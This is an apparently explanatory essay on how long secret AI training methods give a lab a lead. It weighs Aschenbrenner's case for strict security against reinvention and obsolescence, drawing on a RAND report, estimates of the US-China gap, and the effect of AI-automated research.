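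DeepSeek matched leading American models with far fewer resources, but it still needed substantial funding as well as good ideas. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), cites public accounts suggesting that DeepSeek used about a tenth of the computing and budget. The report also notes that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million covers only the final run, not the earlier research and experiments. Analysts estimate that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware.

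### The case for guarding secrets

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for much stricter security in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays. He expected American laboratories to have methods years ahead of China's if they could keep those methods secret, and he thought this lead could be equivalent to having 10 to 100 times as much computing power. In the essay *The Free World Must Prevail*, he also wrote that superintelligence would give its holder a decisive military advantage.

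Aschenbrenner estimated that better methods cut the computing needed by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly a factor of three. At that rate, an advantage equivalent to ten times as much computing takes two years of private progress, and a hundredfold advantage takes four. He expected some further gains from making existing models more useful, which would shorten those times. Even so, a leader could hardly build an advantage that large if rivals reinvented most of its methods within months.

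He wanted the lead mainly to give the United States time to be careful. He argued that a lead of one or two years would give it a reasonable margin for making superintelligence safe, whereas a lead of one or two months would force it into a dangerous race. He accepted that security would slow American research, but he thought that working at 90 percent of full speed and keeping the results was clearly better than working at full speed and having everything stolen.

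That comparison assumes theft is the main danger. If rivals would soon reinvent the methods anyway, a country gains much less by slowing down by 10 percent. One of the secrets Aschenbrenner most wanted to protect was the use of reinforcement learning to get past the limits of ordinary training data. OpenAI named that technique when it announced o1 later that year, and DeepSeek soon matched it. Better security at OpenAI would have made little difference unless the company had also said less in its announcement.

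Aschenbrenner's evidence that companies can keep such secrets came from quantitative trading firms. Several people told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could wipe out their firm's advantage, yet the firms keep their secrets. We are more likely to think of the firms that succeeded, but they do show that a compact idea can stay secret among well-paid people who change jobs. Aschenbrenner thought thousands of people had access to the most important AI secrets, whereas perhaps only dozens needed the details of any one breakthrough.

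Brass-Gershovich and colleagues were more cautious in their July 2026 RAND report. They consulted 20 experts, listed 44 ways an attacker could obtain an algorithmic insight, and described five levels of protection. They did not say which insights deserve protection, but they wanted companies to consider, among other things, how likely others are to discover the insight independently.

They call the time an insight stays valuable its "shelf life". It can end because another party finds the insight or something better replaces it. They write that some insights give an advantage for only weeks, while others might do so for years.

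Obsolescence limits how much security can extend a lead. Without theft, the obscure method with a combined reinvention rate of 0.1 a year would stay exclusive for ten years on average. If better methods replace it at a rate of 1 a year, its advantage lasts an average of only $1/(0.1+1)$ years, or about 11 months. Adding a theft rate of 1 a year shortens that to about six months. Perfect security would therefore add about five months, rather than the nine years we get if we ignore obsolescence.

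A thief can use stolen model weights immediately but needs computing power, data and engineers to use a stolen insight. However, an insight can improve successive generations of models, which is why Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some insights more valuable than any single model. They add that a thief who lacks the resources to use an insight could sell it to someone who has them.

A company can keep its weights solely on guarded servers, while insights also exist in code, messages and people's heads. Securing weights can also achieve more, because rivals can't reinvent the exact file. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a company might reasonably choose their fourth level of protection for its weights and only the second for its insights.

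The two highest security levels would change how researchers live and work. At level four, the company checks their publications, restricts foreign travel and requires them to report relationships. At level five, they can't work from home on the most sensitive insights, and the company may provide living quarters on site. The experts agreed that people are among the weakest points in a company's defences, but disagreed about whether these measures are worth the lost productivity. The answer depends on how much of the risk comes from theft, which nobody has measured.

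### How far behind the followers are

Recent estimates put Chinese AI about three to six months behind the best American models. That gap reflects chips, research, distillation and theft together, so it doesn't measure how long a training method stays secret.

At Aschenbrenner's rate of progress, a lead of three to six months in methods would be worth about as much as having 1.3 to 1.8 times the computing power, far below the 10 to 100 times he hoped for. He could blame that shortfall on American companies' failure to protect their secrets, but DeepSeek's work on R1 suggests that at least some Chinese progress came from reinvention, so better security would recover only part of it.

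A lead of three to six months is near the bottom of Kokotajlo's original range of 0.3 to 3 years. Even a six-month lead would meet his standard only if progress became about 60 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution. A single company seeking a decisive strategic advantage would also have to stay ahead of its American competitors.

Such estimates cover only models that outsiders can test. If an American company used a much better model internally for months before releasing it, its real lead would be longer than the published scores suggest. A Chinese company could also hold back a better model, which would make the American lead shorter than it appears.

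### Whether automated research helps the leader

AI systems that do AI research could change the length of a lead more than any security measure. According to IAPS, a small lead could grow rapidly once one group automates its research. Another RAND report uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a lead that becomes permanent because better AI brings in more business, which pays for still better AI.

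Suppose the leader is six months ahead when its AI starts making its research four times faster. The follower needs six months to reach the same point, and by then the leader has done research that would have taken two years at the old pace. If the follower's AI then speeds up its work fourfold, it can do the same research in another six months. The lead is still six months by the calendar, but the gap in abilities is four times as large.

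Suppose the leader sells its AI to everyone as soon as it works. The follower speeds up at the same moment as the leader and needs only a month and a half to cover its original six months of research. The lead in time shrinks, although the gap in abilities stays the same. A leader that hopes for a decisive strategic advantage therefore has a reason to keep its best research tools to itself, even though selling them would help pay for more chips.

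Both examples assume that the speed-up stops at a factor of four and that each company has the chips to use it. If research keeps accelerating as the AI improves, the gap in abilities could grow much larger before the follower responds. If experiments need more chips than the follower has, automation might mainly help the leader. Similar AI tools could also raise the reinvention rate by leading rivals to the same ideas, as they have led Linux users to the same bugs.

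Theft of weights would matter more once AI could do research, because the thief would gain both a finished model and a workforce to develop the next one. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner worried most that China would steal such an AI just before progress took off. The theft could erase most or all of a long lead, even if the leading country had kept every training method secret.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors later wrote "AI 2040", a plan in which the United States and China are extremely open with each other about AI research to avoid a race, rather than trying to win one with a short lead. Lawfare describes it as a set of recommendations for delaying superintelligence. A government would find such openness easier to accept if it believed that its rival would soon discover most of the secrets anyway.

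### Whether unpublished methods now last longer

AI companies published nearly all their important methods until about 2022. Writing in 2024, Aschenbrenner said the leading laboratories had stopped, and he expected this to open wide gaps between them and leave open models far behind.

Rivals should take longer to reinvent a method when less is published about it. They can learn from a paper which approach worked and skip testing the others, while a finished product may show only that something worked. DeepSeek matched o1 after OpenAI had named the technique, so that case is weak evidence of how long a method would stay secret if its discoverer didn't name it. The secret could last much longer, as it did with porcelain, or rivals might be able to work out the method from the product alone.

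Other changes tend to shorten a lead. More companies can now afford to search for new methods, and AI can help them run experiments. Even a company that publishes nothing has to tell many engineers something about a method before they can use it in a product. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some of the most important insights, such as the attention mechanism behind modern language models, are compact enough to leak in an overheard phone call.

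The MIT data don't show whether secrets have started to last longer. If they had, the best developers' advantages should have grown over time. Mertens and colleagues had too few models from each company to test for this, so they treated each developer's advantage as constant over the whole period.
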